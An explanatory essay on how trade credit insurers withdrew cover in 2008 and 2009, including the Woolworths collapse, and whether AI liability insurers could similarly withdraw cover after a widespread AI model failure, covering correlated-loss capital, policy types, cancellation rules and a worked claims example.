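# Insurers' withdrawal of cover in 2008 and whether AI liability insurance would survive a sector-wide failure

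## Insurance, correlated losses and the question

Trade credit insurance pays a supplier when a business customer does not pay its invoices. In 2008 and 2009, insurers cancelled or reduced this cover as more customers stopped paying, so many suppliers lost their protection just as their risk rose. There is now a similar worry that insurers covering makers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) against lawsuits might withdraw cover if many AI systems failed together.

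Woolworths, a British high-street chain, was the most prominent casualty of the 2008 withdrawal. In the June 2009 issue of *The Treasurer*, the Association of Corporate Treasurers' magazine, Graham Buck reported that Atradius and Euler Hermes stopped covering the chain's suppliers in the autumn of 2008, and Coface followed in October. These three insurers dominate trade credit insurance worldwide. Suppliers had to press for earlier payment, and Woolworths had collapsed by the end of the year. Its sales had long been sluggish, so the insurers could fairly say they had judged the situation correctly, though the head of another retail chain called them "fair-weather friends".

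### How an insurer carries risk

An insurer covers many customers, each of whom faces a small chance of a large loss. It does not need to know which customers will claim in a given year, because pooling a thousand of them keeps the number of claims close to its average. Pooling depends on the losses being independent, meaning that one customer's loss has nothing to do with another's. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independence of losses among six conditions that make a risk insurable, alongside a bounded maximum loss and a premium that both sides can accept.

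The premium starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size. The insurer adds its running costs and a charge for capital, the money that the owners keep in the company to pay claims when premiums fall short. The insurer, its regulator or a rating agency decides how bad a year the insurer should be able to survive, say the worst in 200 or in 1,000, and the insurer holds enough capital to pay that year's claims in full. The owners want a return on this money every year, including the great majority of years when premiums cover the claims, and customers pay for that return in their premiums.

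Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. *Trade Credit Insurance* (Jones, 2010), a primer for the World Bank, describes the two usual forms. Under a proportional treaty, the reinsurer takes an agreed share of the premiums and the losses. Under an excess-of-loss treaty, the insurer pays all losses up to a set amount, and the reinsurer pays all or part of the rest. The big trade credit groups passed on about half of their business through such treaties. Capital and reinsurance together determine an insurer's capacity, the amount of loss it is willing and able to take on.

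Reinsurance only moves a loss to another company, though. A reinsurer that backs twenty insurers gains little from spreading its risk among them if one event hits all twenty, and it then has its own reasons to charge more or offer less cover at the next renewal.

### One average loss, two portfolios

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of producing a $1 million claim. It expects ten claims, or $10 million, a year, so it must charge each customer at least $10,000. If the claims are independent, the actual number is rarely far from ten, and even the worst year in 1,000 brings only about 21. Premiums cover ten of those, and the insurer needs roughly $11 million of capital for the other eleven.

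Now suppose the policies share a cause of loss, with a 0.5% chance each year of a shock that hits half of them at once. In all other years there are about 7.5 claims instead of ten, so the expected annual loss stays the same. The worst year in 1,000 is now a shock year with roughly 500 claims, which raises the capital needed from $11 million to about $495 million.

| | Independent claims | With a shared shock |
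|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | 10 | 10 |
| Average claims in a year without a shock | 10 | 7.5 |
| Worst year in 100 | 18 claims | 15 claims |
| Worst year in 1,000 | 21 claims | about 505 claims |
| Capital needed per policy | $11,000 | $495,000 |
| Capital per policy if the insurer sells 10,000 | $3,200 | $494,000 |

If the owners want 8% a year on their capital, that adds $880 to the premium for independent risks and $39,600 to the premium for risks exposed to the same shock. Before running costs, customers would pay about $10,900 for the independent risks and $49,600 for the correlated ones, although the average loss is the same. Many customers would decline cover at the higher price, and for some that would be the right decision.

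Growth does not help either, because with the shock, selling ten times as many policies barely changes the capital needed behind each one. If claims were independent, it would cut that capital by more than two thirds, because good and bad luck would cancel out. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result for insurance of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as editing code or changing a database. If q is the chance of a shock, S the average cost per policy in a shock year and I the average cost in an ordinary year, the variance of the average cost per policy approaches q(1 − q)(S − I)² as the number of policies grows. For independent claims, it would approach zero. With the invented numbers above, the formula gives a standard deviation of about $35,000 per policy, three and a half times the expected loss, however large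 the insurer becomes.

Xu and colleagues also simulated a portfolio of AI agents and found that pricing each customer accurately did not keep an insurer solvent. A heavy surcharge for extreme losses raised the solvency rate, meaning how often premiums alone covered claims and administration, from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers then bought the cover. The simulated loss sizes come from public incidents and assumptions, since insurers have no body of settled AI agent claims, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages.

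The most worrying result in the table is the worst year in 100, where the portfolio with the shock looks safer than the one without. In 199 years out of 200, its claims record will usually look better too. An insurer that set prices from twenty years of its own claims would probably conclude that it was overcharging.

For trade credit insurers, the shared shock is a recession. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, describes the effect in its *Issues note on macroprudential aspects of trade credit insurance* (2022). While the economy grows, most defaults result from individual firms' bad luck, and premiums from other policies cover the losses. In a contraction, defaults rise together. If several countries contract at once, as they did in 2008, spreading policies across borders also protects insurers much less.

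Real insurers are less exposed than the hypothetical one. They hold capital against many kinds of business, whose losses need not rise together. Storms, for example, do not become more frequent when companies stop paying their invoices. Insurers can also cap what each policy pays. But an insurer with correlated losses can only raise a great deal of capital, pass the risk on, keep the risk and hope the losses do not occur, or reserve the right to reduce cover when a shock looks near.

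Insurers of mortgage-backed securities carried the risk in 2008, and some needed a bailout. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, draws its lesson for AI from them, arguing that they had insured products too opaque for them to assess and should have demanded more transparency. Trade credit insurers, by contrast, had kept the right to reduce their cover and exercised it.

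### Who is paid, for what and how soon

A toy manufacturer might ship €100,000 of goods to a chain of shops and give the chain 60 days to pay. The manufacturer's insurer has set a credit limit for the chain, which is the most it will cover on that buyer. If the chain goes bankrupt, the insurer pays the manufacturer an agreed share of the invoice. Jones puts the usual maximum at 85% to 90%, which gives the manufacturer a reason to choose its customers carefully. If the chain is only late, the manufacturer must first try to collect the debt itself during a waiting period, usually of 60 to 180 days. After paying, the insurer can pursue the chain for the money. The invoice fixes the size of the loss from the start, and the process is often over within a year.

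Liability insurance pays the insured's legal costs and the damages it owes to others. For example, a lender might use an AI model to screen applications, and the model might wrongly reject several hundred people, who sue. The lender is a deployer, a company that uses an AI model in its own business or product; the company that built the model is its developer. The lender's insurer pays the lawyers and later, perhaps, a settlement, so most of the money may go to people who never signed the insurance contract. The amount is unknown until a court decides it or the parties settle. One claim can also involve policies from many years. For harm that builds up gradually, a draft American Law Institute rule splits the judgment or settlement equally among the years in which the harm took place, according to The ALI Adviser's *Allocation in Long-Tail Harm Claims Covered by Occurrence-Based Policies*.

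US tax rules give an idea of how long insurers take to pay claims. Insurers must discount their unpaid claims for tax purposes, using factors that the IRS derives from industry payment records and publishes in *Rev. Proc. 2023-10* (2023). For general business liability policies that cover harm done during the year, the factor implies that insurers pay outstanding claims, on average, between three and a half and four years after the year ends. Some payments arrive more than a decade later. For damage to cars, the average wait is about seven months.

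These differences affect how much an insurer can reduce its exposure by cutting cover. Trade Treasury Payments' *What is trade credit insurance* points out that a trade credit policy is unusual because the risk lies with a third party, the policyholder's customer. The insurer can therefore lower the limit on one financially weak buyer without changing the rest of the policy. Atradius tells prospective customers that it monitors buyers' finances and adjusts limits throughout the policy term. A lower limit applies only to future shipments, and the insurer still covers goods already delivered. But most invoices for those goods fall due within six months, so an insurer that stops covering new shipments quickly sheds most of its exposure to the buyer.

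A trade credit insurer can cut cover on a single buyer, but a liability insurer has no equivalent option because the insured company is itself the source of the risk. It can withdraw cover only by cancelling the policy, refusing to renew it, or adding an exclusion, which is a clause that removes a named kind of loss. After withdrawing, it may still have to pay for harm already done, depending on whether the policy covers claims made during its term or harm done during its term. The difference between the two kinds of insurance is slightly smaller for AI. A deployer that relies on someone else's model depends on that developer's competence roughly as a supplier depends on a buyer's solvency, and a liability insurer could in principle single out one model as a trade credit insurer would single out one buyer.

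### The argument from 2008 to AI

The case for expecting AI insurers to repeat the episode runs as follows.

1. Trade credit insurers cut cover in 2008 and 2009 as losses arrived together.
2. Their contracts allowed them to do so, and capital and information gave them reason to.
3. AI failures could strike many insured firms at once.
4. AI liability insurers would have the same power to cut cover and the same reasons.

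So AI cover would shrink when developers and deployers needed it most. The sections that follow test each premise in turn.

The historical claim in premise 1 is the least controversial. Jones reports that many businesses lost their cover as insurers foresaw large losses, in a period when claims roughly doubled as a share of premiums. It is still unclear how deep the cuts went and how much of the fall in insured trade came from suppliers selling less.

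Premise 2 attributes the cuts to insurers' power to withdraw cover, their capital requirements and new information about risks. These causes are the only part of the 2008 episode that can carry over to AI. The ESRB notes that the price of a trade credit policy is usually fixed for a year, while the insurer may withdraw cover on any buyer at any time for future deliveries. It also notes that regulators base capital requirements on past losses, which were low partly because insurers cut cover in earlier recessions. An insurer that kept its cover in place in the next recession might therefore face losses that its capital was never meant to absorb. Kousky, in *Revised Risk Assessments and the Insurance Industry*, finds that when an extreme event changes insurers' assessment of a risk, they reconsider their prices, their exposure and whom they will accept.

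Premise 3 is a forecast, and the arguments for it rest on how the industry is built. Leung and colleagues argue that many businesses depend on a few developers' models, so one faulty update could produce claims from all of them at once. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a single model failure could cause thousands of correlated losses and judges that no insurer has yet priced this risk credibly. Insurers seem to agree that losses are becoming more correlated. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* warns customers that AI makes losses more severe, more correlated and more uncertain. When Leung and colleagues wrote, in June 2026, no AI failure had yet produced insured losses large enough to force governments and insurers to act.

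The argument is most likely to fail at premise 4. Liability insurers can't cut a credit limit mid-policy as trade credit insurers can, so they may have to wait for renewal to withdraw cover. They may also withdraw it before any disaster. CSIS cites a report that by April 2026 US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages from corporate policies. If insurers use those exclusions widely, many firms would already lack AI cover when a sector-wide failure began (a flaw, attack or outage that causes losses at many developers or deployers within a short period). The conclusion also assumes that nobody would step in, but the British government offered top-up trade credit cover in 2009, and governments across the EU supported the trade credit insurance market in 2020.

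The reasons may differ too, especially in the information insurers have. A retailer nearing insolvency pays late and files weak accounts, and a trade credit insurer can act on both before the collapse. An AI model with a hidden flaw may work normally until claims begin, so its insurers would have no warning. They would owe whatever their policies promised for the first wave of claims, and any cut in cover would affect firms renewing afterwards.

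## How cover can stop protecting the insured

What an insurer owes for a first wave of AI claims depends partly on the type of policy it sold. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, even if the claim comes years later. A claims-made policy covers claims first made against the insured during the policy period, and the harm may have happened earlier. New York's insurance regulators disapprove of claims-made policies because they tend to protect customers less and can leave gaps in cover, according to a state appeals court ruling, *Segal Co. v Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's, London* (Ellerin, 2005). But insurers usually sell cover for mistakes in technology and professional services on claims-made terms, so many AI companies have to accept these gaps.

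An insured company can lose its protection in several ways, and not all of them involve an insurer deciding to leave.

| How protection ends | Who decides | How quickly | Effect on harm already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation during the policy period | The insurer, within its contract and state law | Usually 5 to 30 days | None under an occurrence policy; under a claims-made policy, later claims may lose cover |
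| Refusal to renew | The insurer | When the policy expires | As for cancellation |
| New exclusion or lower limit at renewal | The insurer makes the offer; the insured accepts or leaves | When the new policy starts | As for cancellation, but only for the losses affected |
| Earlier claims use up the limit | Nobody | As the insurer pays claims | Later claims go unpaid under either type of policy |
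| Refusal to pay | The insurer, then perhaps a court | At once, though a dispute can last years | The claim in dispute may go unpaid |
| Insurer's insolvency | A court or regulator | Sometimes with little warning | Payment may be late, partial or absent |

### Cutting cover during the policy period

Trade credit policies put almost no conditions on the insurer's right to cut a buyer's credit limit. QBE's *Comprehensive Losses Occurring (EU) Trade Credit Insurance Policy* (2021) leaves the decision to "the Insurer's sole discretion". A sample policy from Atradius is just as broad and also lets the insurer withdraw cover for a whole country. But under a small-business policy from Allianz Trade, a cut affects only deliveries made from 30 days after the first notification, and some insurers sell limits they cannot cancel.

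The policy stays in force after such a cut. QBE can cancel the whole policy only on grounds that the contract or the law allows, such as unpaid premiums. A supplier may therefore hold a valid policy that no longer covers the customers it worries about, and under the Atradius sample it would still owe a minimum premium for the year.

QBE's protection for goods already shipped excludes any that the supplier could have stopped before they left the country. QBE also requires the buyer's insolvency or other default to fall within the policy period. A supplier whose policy ends in December without renewal could therefore be uninsured for goods it shipped in November if the buyer defaults after the policy ends. Atradius avoids this problem by continuing to cover unpaid invoices after the policy expires.

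A cut by one insurer can also trigger a cut by another. Some suppliers buy a second policy to top up the credit limit they get from their main insurer. Under QBE's *Top-up (EU) Trade Credit Insurance Policy Wording*, the top-up limit on a buyer falls automatically and immediately when the main insurer reduces its limit.

American liability insurers may start with a similar freedom. For motor insurance, the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Common Policy Conditions* (1998) adopts conditions from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wordings. These conditions let an insurer cancel the entire policy on 10 days' notice for unpaid premiums and on 30 days' notice for any other reason.

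State law then removes much of that freedom. Every state has rules on cancellation, according to Locke Lord's *LL Surplus Lines Series Entry 7* (2019), and many allow it mid-term only for specific reasons. Once a new commercial liability policy has run for 60 days, section 3426 of New York's Insurance Law (*Commercial lines insurance; cancellation and renewal provisions*, New York State Senate, 2022) lets the insurer cancel it only on listed grounds and with 15 days' notice. The grounds include unpaid premiums, fraud and a material change in the risk.

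A newly discovered flaw in an AI model might not count as a material change. A material change must occur after the policy starts, and it must make a loss substantially more likely than the insurer had contemplated. If the model had the flaw all along, only the insurer's knowledge has changed. The insurer would have a better case for a material change if the developer introduced the flaw in an update during the policy period, or if the insured kept using the model after learning of the problem.

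Some of the permitted grounds for cancellation concern the insurer's finances, and those could matter more in a sector-wide failure. In New York, an insurer may cancel if the state regulator finds that keeping its current volume of business would endanger its solvency. The *Illinois Amendatory Endorsement*, an addition that adapts a policy to Illinois law, lists loss of reinsurance as a ground, provided the state regulator receives certification of the loss. So if reinsurers pulled out after a wave of AI claims, an insurer using that wording might be able to cancel a customer's policy even if that customer's models had worked properly.

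These protections are often weaker in the surplus-lines market, where insurers without a licence in the customer's state take on risks that licensed insurers have turned down. Much specialty cover comes from this market. New York exempts surplus-lines policies from section 3426. California exempts commercial ones from its cancellation rules, so only the terms of the policy apply, according to SLACAL, the state's surplus line association. But Locke Lord finds that Vermont applies its rules to surplus lines and that Indiana probably does, while Illinois does not. In some states, whether the rules apply depends on the insurance department's unwritten position.

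Where only the policy's terms govern cancellation, those terms vary widely. A writer for the Big I, an association of US insurance agents, has seen surplus-lines policies that let the insurer cancel without a reason on five days' notice. Corvus Insurance's *Corvus Smart Tech E&O Insurance*, whose liability section covers mistakes in technology services on a claims-made basis, lets the insurer cancel only for unpaid premiums. An AI company that buys surplus-lines cover may therefore depend more on its policy's cancellation clause than on any statute for protection against cancellation.

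### Ending or shrinking cover at renewal

Refusing to renew is much easier than cancelling. New York insurers do not have to choose a ground from a set list, but they must state a reason and give 60 to 120 days' notice. The same notice applies if they will renew only with a new exclusion, a lower limit or a premium increase of more than 10%. For the largest customers, with revenue above $100 million and liability premiums of at least $500,000 a year, the minimum notice is 30 days.

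New York's rules, which legislators overhauled in 1986 during a national shortage of liability insurance, slow an insurer's exit but do not prevent it. If a late notice arrives before the policy expires, the old terms continue for 60 days after the notice, and if it arrives after expiry, they generally continue for another year. An insurer that wants to drop more than 1% of a market within six months must also submit a plan for orderly withdrawal to the regulator at least 45 days before it sends the notices, though the statute does not require the regulator to approve the plan.

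An insurer can also offer terms so poor that they amount to a refusal. Segal, an employee benefits consulting firm, had claims-made policies from underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Between 1999 and 2001 the underwriters paid more than $21 million in claims and collected $1.52 million in premiums. For 2003 they offered to renew the firm's main policy with the same $5 million limit. The deductible, the part of each claim that the firm pays itself, would rise from $250,000 to $7.5 million, and the annual premium would rise from $218,500 to $3.25 million.

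Segal treated this offer as a refusal to renew, because a refusal would have entitled it to buy an extended reporting period, which is extra time after a claims-made policy ends in which the insurer still accepts claims about earlier mistakes. However, the policy stated that an offer with a different premium or deductible was not a refusal. The judges held that the underwriters did not have to sell Segal the extension.

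New York's Regulation 121, reproduced by Justia, sets minimum standards for claims-made policies. When such a policy ends, the insurer must keep accepting claims for at least 60 days and offer an extended reporting period of one or three years. But surplus-lines policies like Segal's are exempt. An insurer that only worsens the terms also need not offer an extension for large companies and policies with high limits. The companies most likely to buy $25 million of AI cover may therefore get the least help from these rules.

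Setting a later retroactive date is a less obvious way to shrink cover. A claims-made policy does not cover mistakes made before its retroactive date, which normally stays the same at each renewal. If the insurer moved the date to January 1, 2028, the new policy would not cover mistakes made in 2027, and the old policy would no longer cover new claims. Regulation 121 forbids such a change while the insurer keeps renewing the policy.

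An exclusion added at renewal can also remove cover for earlier mistakes. If an insurer added an AI exclusion to a claims-made policy in January 2028, the insured could lose cover for AI mistakes it made in 2027 that nobody had yet complained about. The same exclusion in an occurrence policy would leave harm that happened in 2027 covered.

### Exhausted limits and unpaid claims

An insured can also run out of cover even if its insurer keeps its promises. Most liability policies have an aggregate limit, the most the insurer will pay for all claims in the policy period. Under the Corvus policy, both legal costs and damages count towards this limit. Once the limit is used up, the insurer may stop defending open claims. If one AI flaw led to many lawsuits, the companies that sued or settled first could use up the limit before later claimants reached court.

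An insurer may also dispute a claim. Stephenson Harwood's *Commodities in Focus Weekly 122* describes a trade credit case in which QBE avoided paying a company called Novita. The court held that the policy made payment conditional on documents that QBE had reasonably requested, and that Novita had failed to supply them. Exclusions that nobody thought about when buying the policy can also prevent payment. The lender in the earlier example, whose AI model wrongly rejected loan applicants, might struggle to claim under the Corvus policy because the policy excludes all discrimination, including on the basis of financial condition.

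If an insurer fails, state guaranty funds may pay some of its customers' claims. These funds mostly protect customers of licensed insurers, and the Big I writer knew of only one, in New Jersey, for surplus lines. New York law also tries to preserve any option the policy gave the customer to buy an extended reporting period, which covers later claims. When a claims-made insurer goes into liquidation or rehabilitation, the New York State Senate's *Claims-made policies; special requirements* directs the regulator to arrange this cover at an additional premium.

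### Notice of circumstances and related claims

If a company with a claims-made policy learns of a problem that could lead to claims, it can describe the problem to its insurer in a notice of circumstances before anyone sues. Later claims about that problem are treated as if they had been made on the date of the notice, so the policy in force on that date applies to them. The Delaware Supreme Court emphasised in *In re Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc. Insurance Appeals* (2025) that such notice benefits the insured.

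The Corvus policy requires the company to give this notice as soon as practicable once a senior executive learns of circumstances that could reasonably result in a claim. The notice must identify potential claimants, describe the potential loss and state when the company first became aware of the problem. A deployer might know that a model is faulty months before it can identify which customers the fault has harmed. Telling the insurer only that it uses the model probably would not be enough.

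A related-claims clause can also bring a late claim under an earlier policy. Under the Corvus version, all claims arising from the same or related facts count as a single claim, first made when the earliest of them arrived. In Alexion, the company had told its insurers about an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and shareholders sued it in a later policy year. The court found a "meaningful linkage" between the conduct in both matters, so the lawsuit fell under the earlier year's policies. Barnes & Thornburg's *Related or Not Related* puts the earlier year's cover at $85 million and the later year's at $105 million. A related-claims clause can therefore help a company that has since lost its cover, but a company that has kept its cover may have only one year's limit for all the related claims.

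Lawyers will often disagree about whether claims are related. A shared flaw in one model seems a strong link between claims, but customers might have used the model for different jobs and suffered different kinds of loss. An insurer that had stopped renewing policies would want to show that the later claims were separate. If it had renewed, it might prefer to treat them all as one claim.

### A model flaw in 2027

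Suppose a company uses an AI model to prepare customs declarations for importers. It has a $25 million claims-made policy for 2027, with terms like those of the Corvus policy. In June it discovers that the model has been assigning goods to the wrong tariff categories since January, and it stops using the model. Three importers make claims by December. The insurer declines to renew, and 40 more importers make claims in 2028.

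If we assume for simplicity that each claim costs $1 million including legal fees, that all the harm happened in 2027 and that there is no deductible, the claims total $43 million.

| Policy and circumstances | Paid on the 3 claims from 2027 | Paid on the 40 claims from 2028 | Left for the company to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims-made; no notice of circumstances; claims unrelated | $3m | $0 | $40m |
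| Claims-made; notice of circumstances given in 2027 | $3m | $22m | $18m |
| Claims-made; no notice of circumstances; claims related | $3m | $22m | $18m |
| Claims-made; no notice of circumstances; claims unrelated; extended reporting period bought | $3m | $22m | $18m |
| Occurrence; with or without notice of circumstances | $3m | $22m | $18m |

A letter to the insurer in 2027 could be worth $22 million. The company could hope that a court would treat the claims as related, but it could not count on that. Even if the court did, the insurer might object that the company had reported the later claims after the policy's deadline.

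An extended reporting period is another way to recover the $22 million. Under the Corvus terms, the company must request and pay for it within 30 days of the policy ending. It does not increase the limit, and the three claims from 2027 have already used $3 million, so $22 million remains. The period would have to last long enough for all 40 importers to make their claims.

Renewing the policy would not have solved the problem. The Corvus policy excludes circumstances that a senior executive knew about before the policy period began and could reasonably have expected to lead to a claim. A 2028 policy on those terms, from the old insurer or a new one, would exclude claims arising from the flaw discovered in June 2027. Without notice of circumstances, the 40 later claims could go uncovered, because they arrived too late for the old policy and the company already knew about the flaw when the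 new one began.

The occurrence policy is simpler because only the date of the harm matters. The company should still report the problem promptly, but it does not need a special notice to keep later claims within the 2027 policy. If half of the harm had happened in 2026, and the company had held an identical policy that year, $21.5 million in claims would fall under each policy and the insurers would pay everything. In practice, the company would probably struggle to buy occurrence cover for financial losses of this kind.

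A flaw that nobody notices until 2028 would be worse, because the company cannot give notice of a problem it does not know about. If the claims-made insurer has declined to renew, the company would need an extended reporting period or a new policy with a retroactive date early enough to include 2027.

### When a liability insurer can withdraw

The customs company's insurer has few options in June. Under the Corvus terms, it cannot cancel while the company pays its premiums. Under other terms, a licensed insurer in New York would need one of the permitted grounds to cancel, and a surplus-lines insurer might only have to give the notice its contract requires. Even then, the company would have at least a few days to send a notice of circumstances.

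An insurer's main opportunity to withdraw comes when the policy is due for renewal. If the policy expires on December 31 and New York's ordinary rules apply, the insurer must send notice of non-renewal between September 2 and November 1. It can instead offer a renewal with an AI exclusion, a lower limit or a much higher deductible. Neither step releases it from claims already made, or from later claims about circumstances the policyholder has properly reported. If a widely used model is flawed, hundreds of deployers could report the flaw to the insurer within a few weeks. That would commit it to paying their claims, up to each policy's limit, before it could withdraw.

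Policies expire throughout the year, so an insurer needs time to withdraw from a whole market. Suppose an insurer decides at the end of June to stop covering AI companies, and its policies expire at an even rate. Without notice rules, about half would have ended by the end of December. A licensed insurer in New York would probably have ended fewer than 40%, because it would first have to submit its withdrawal plan and wait 45 days, during which some policies would renew on their old terms. A trade credit insurer that made the same decision could stop covering new shipments the next day.

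## What trade credit insurers did in 2008 and 2009

Three groups made most of the decisions about whom to stop covering in 2008. Euler Hermes, Atradius and Coface held more than 85% of the world market for trade credit insurance, according to Jones, so a supplier that lost cover on a customer had few other insurers to try. The ESRB thinks this concentration may make cuts in cover worse during a recession.

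Only about 20% of British suppliers usually had credit insurance, according to Insurance Times, a trade publication. But those suppliers often sold to the same large customers, so one insurer's decision about a supermarket or a builder could affect all of them at once.

### From cheap cover to cuts

Before the crisis, cover was cheap and easy to get. Stuart Lawson, who ran the trade credit business of the insurance broker Aon, told the magazine of the Association of Corporate Treasurers (ACT) that premium rates had fallen by 35% to 40% in five years while insured exposure had risen by about 45%. If both figures describe the same customers, insurers were covering about 45% more exposure for roughly 10% less premium. Lawson thought many of them had pursued growth instead of assessing risks properly. They had also tended to treat a lack of bad news about a company as a sign that it was sound.

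Then companies began to fail in large numbers. Fabrice Desnos, chief executive of Euler Hermes in Britain, reported in *When it Comes Down to Trust …* (Desnos, 2009) that 3,267 British companies entered some form of insolvency in 2007 and 6,274 in 2008. Desnos expected about 9,000 in 2009. Many surviving companies paid late. British insurers' trade credit claims rose from £257 million in 2007 to £360 million in 2008, and in the last quarter of 2008 they received 51% more claims than a year earlier.

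The insurers cut cover most heavily in retail, construction and property. The cuts reached heavy industry in February 2009, when Euler Hermes reduced cover for suppliers of the steelmaker Corus after world demand for steel fell. Cripps and Ball, writing for *The Grocer*, counted hundreds of companies in the food trade, from small businesses to large manufacturers such as Premier Foods and Bakkavör, whose suppliers had lost some or all of their cover.

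Some of these cuts had little to do with the individual company. Susan Ross of Aon told the ACT's magazine that the big insurers could not review every buyer when they worried about a sector or a country, so they made "a lot of machine-driven decisions". A sound retailer could therefore lose cover because other retailers were failing.

Suppliers that kept their cover paid more for it. Premiums for Aon's clients rose by about 25% on average, and Atradius warned small businesses that they might have to bear 15% or 20% of each loss instead of the usual 10%. Amlin, an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, stopped selling trade credit insurance. Meanwhile, demand grew. Coface received 60% more applications from American companies in 2008, and Desnos complained of businesses that had ignored credit insurance a year earlier and "suddenly think it is a good idea". By April 2009 the shortage in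 Britain was bad enough for the government to offer top-up cover.

### Woolworths

Insurers withdrew cover from Woolworths' suppliers in stages. In the summer of 2008 they reduced cover for companies that supplied the chain's entertainment business, according to The Independent's *Fears grow for future of Woolworths*. By September, Euler Hermes and Atradius had stopped offering new cover on Woolworths and cancelled some existing cover. The chain was about to announce its half-year results, and forecasts of the loss ranged from about £10 million to £30 million.

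Coface decided to withdraw cover from Woolworths at the end of September, according to Retail Week, and Atradius dropped EUK, the chain's entertainment distributor, at about the same time. When DIY Week's *Last credit insurer pulls out of Woolworths* (2008) reported Coface's decision on 9 October, none of the three insurers (Coface, Atradius and Euler Hermes) covered new deliveries to the shops, and only Euler Hermes still covered EUK.

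Mattel, the world's largest toymaker, had stopped supplying Woolworths in September, according to The Independent's *Peacocks hit as credit insurer cuts back cover for suppliers*, although Woolworths insisted that it was trading as normal with its suppliers. RNZ's *Woolworths goes under in UK* (2008) reported that the chain also had to pay cash for goods. It went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, in the last week of November, with 815 shops, 25,000 employees and £385 million of debt.

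Insurers had withdrawn cover before Woolworths collapsed, but they still had to pay some of its suppliers' claims. They still covered invoices for goods delivered before the cut, and retailers like Woolworths took as long as 90 days to pay. An invoice for toys delivered in early September would have fallen due in early December, after the chain had failed. Some suppliers also had policies that insurers could not cancel. Euler Hermes told investors to expect about €52 million of Woolworths claims, enough to add 15 percentage points to its claims ratio for the quarter, according to the company statement quoted in HEXUS's *Worsening claims environment*. Some of that money probably went to suppliers of EUK. Euler Hermes lost €68 million in the last quarter of 2008, according to a later Insurance Times article, *Euler Hermes speaks out over Thomas Cook claims*.

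### How losing cover can hasten a failure

A supplier whose insurer cuts the limit on a customer can demand payment in advance, stop supplying, or keep selling uninsured. One food supplier told Cripps and Ball that it asked for payment in advance and usually stopped supplying customers who refused. It sold uninsured only to a few major customers it knew very well. Selling uninsured could also lead a supplier's own bank to reduce its credit, as lenders often did when a company's customers had lost cover.

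For the customer, this amounts to losing a loan. Suppose a retail chain buys £10 million of goods a month and pays after 90 days. It owes its suppliers about £30 million, interest-free. If they all start demanding cash on delivery, the chain must pay £60 million over the next three months instead of £30 million, because it has to pay for new goods as well as the old invoices. In a good year, a bank might lend it the extra £30 million. Banks were much less willing to lend in the autumn of 2008, and retailers need their largest deliveries just before Christmas.

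Suppliers also have to guess what other suppliers will do. Even a supplier that believes the chain is sound may want its money early if it expects others to demand cash, since their demands could leave the chain unable to pay. This works like a bank run, and news that an insurer has withdrawn cover can start one.

Insurers replied that these companies were failing anyway. Nick Starling of the Association of British Insurers (ABI) called the loss of cover "a symptom of a failing business, not a cause". Desnos argued that cutting a limit gives the supplier a useful warning. Suppliers' margins are too thin to absorb a bad debt, and often their only sensible course is to avoid the risk. Duncan Swift of the consultancy Grant Thornton told Cripps and Ball that losing cover is a nuisance for a healthy company, which can accept tighter payment terms and borrow a little more, but that it can push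 a company already short of cash "over the edge".

Woolworths' failure after losing cover does not show whether insurers predicted its collapse or helped cause it, because the result would be the same either way. DSG, the owner of Dixons and PC World, also lost cover but survived the recession, as did Premier Foods and Bakkavör, so losing cover was not enough by itself to make a company fail. Woolworths was much weaker than these companies. It had been losing market share for years, and last-minute talks to find a buyer failed.

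The withdrawal of cover probably hastened the collapse of Woolworths rather than caused it. That was still serious, because with normal credit the chain might have traded through its best weeks of the year and had longer to look for a buyer, though it might also have run up larger debts to suppliers before failing. The collapse also helped bring down Zavvi, a music and entertainment retailer that, according to the ACT's magazine, was widely seen as much more viable than Woolworths.

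### Claims rose while cover fell

The claims figures show that credit insurers did pay in 2008, though critics sometimes describe it as the year they failed to. The table uses figures from the International Credit Insurance & Surety Association (ICISA), whose members write more than 95% of the world's trade credit insurance. Godier's *Claims & recoveries report* gives the claims after deducting reinsurance and money recovered from buyers. The premiums in the last column are estimates, calculated by dividing the claims by the ratio.

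| Year | Claims paid | Claims as a share of premiums | Implied premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | €2.06bn | 45.6% | €4.5bn |
| 2008 | €4.46bn | 84.9% | €5.2bn |
| 2009 | €4.53bn | 87.0% | €5.2bn |
| 2010 | €2.03bn | 36.3% | €5.6bn |

Claims more than doubled in 2008 and stayed at that level in 2009. A Coface director told Godier that claims ratios reached historic highs at many insurers. These ratios leave out running costs, so many insurers probably lost money on trade credit insurance in both years. The rating agency Moody's put credit insurers' loss after the 2008 crisis at 20% of shareholders' equity, according to Informa Insurance News 24's *European credit insurers now more resilient, says Moody's*.

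The cuts applied only to later shipments, so insurers could pay record claims while reducing their cover. An insurer might pay a supplier for its September deliveries to a bankrupt customer and withdraw its cover on three other customers in the same week.

The cuts also help explain why claims fell so quickly. Robert Nijhout, ICISA's executive director, told Godier that heavy losses lasted two years this time, compared with three or four in the early 1980s, when insurers underwrote by hand. By 2010 the claims ratio was lower than before the crisis. Higher prices and the economic recovery also lowered the ratio, and ICISA's figures don't show how much of the fall came from cutting limits.

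Mike Holley, the chief executive of the credit insurer Equinox Global, told Godier that "in the worst crisis in living memory we didn't pay enough claims." Holley pointed out that the three big groups' claims ratios never passed 90%. He thought insurers compete on price until premiums are too low, then have to cancel limits in a downturn, and customers conclude that the product isn't worth buying. He argued that if the industry had paid more in 2008 and 2009, more companies would buy credit insurance and they would pay higher prices for it.

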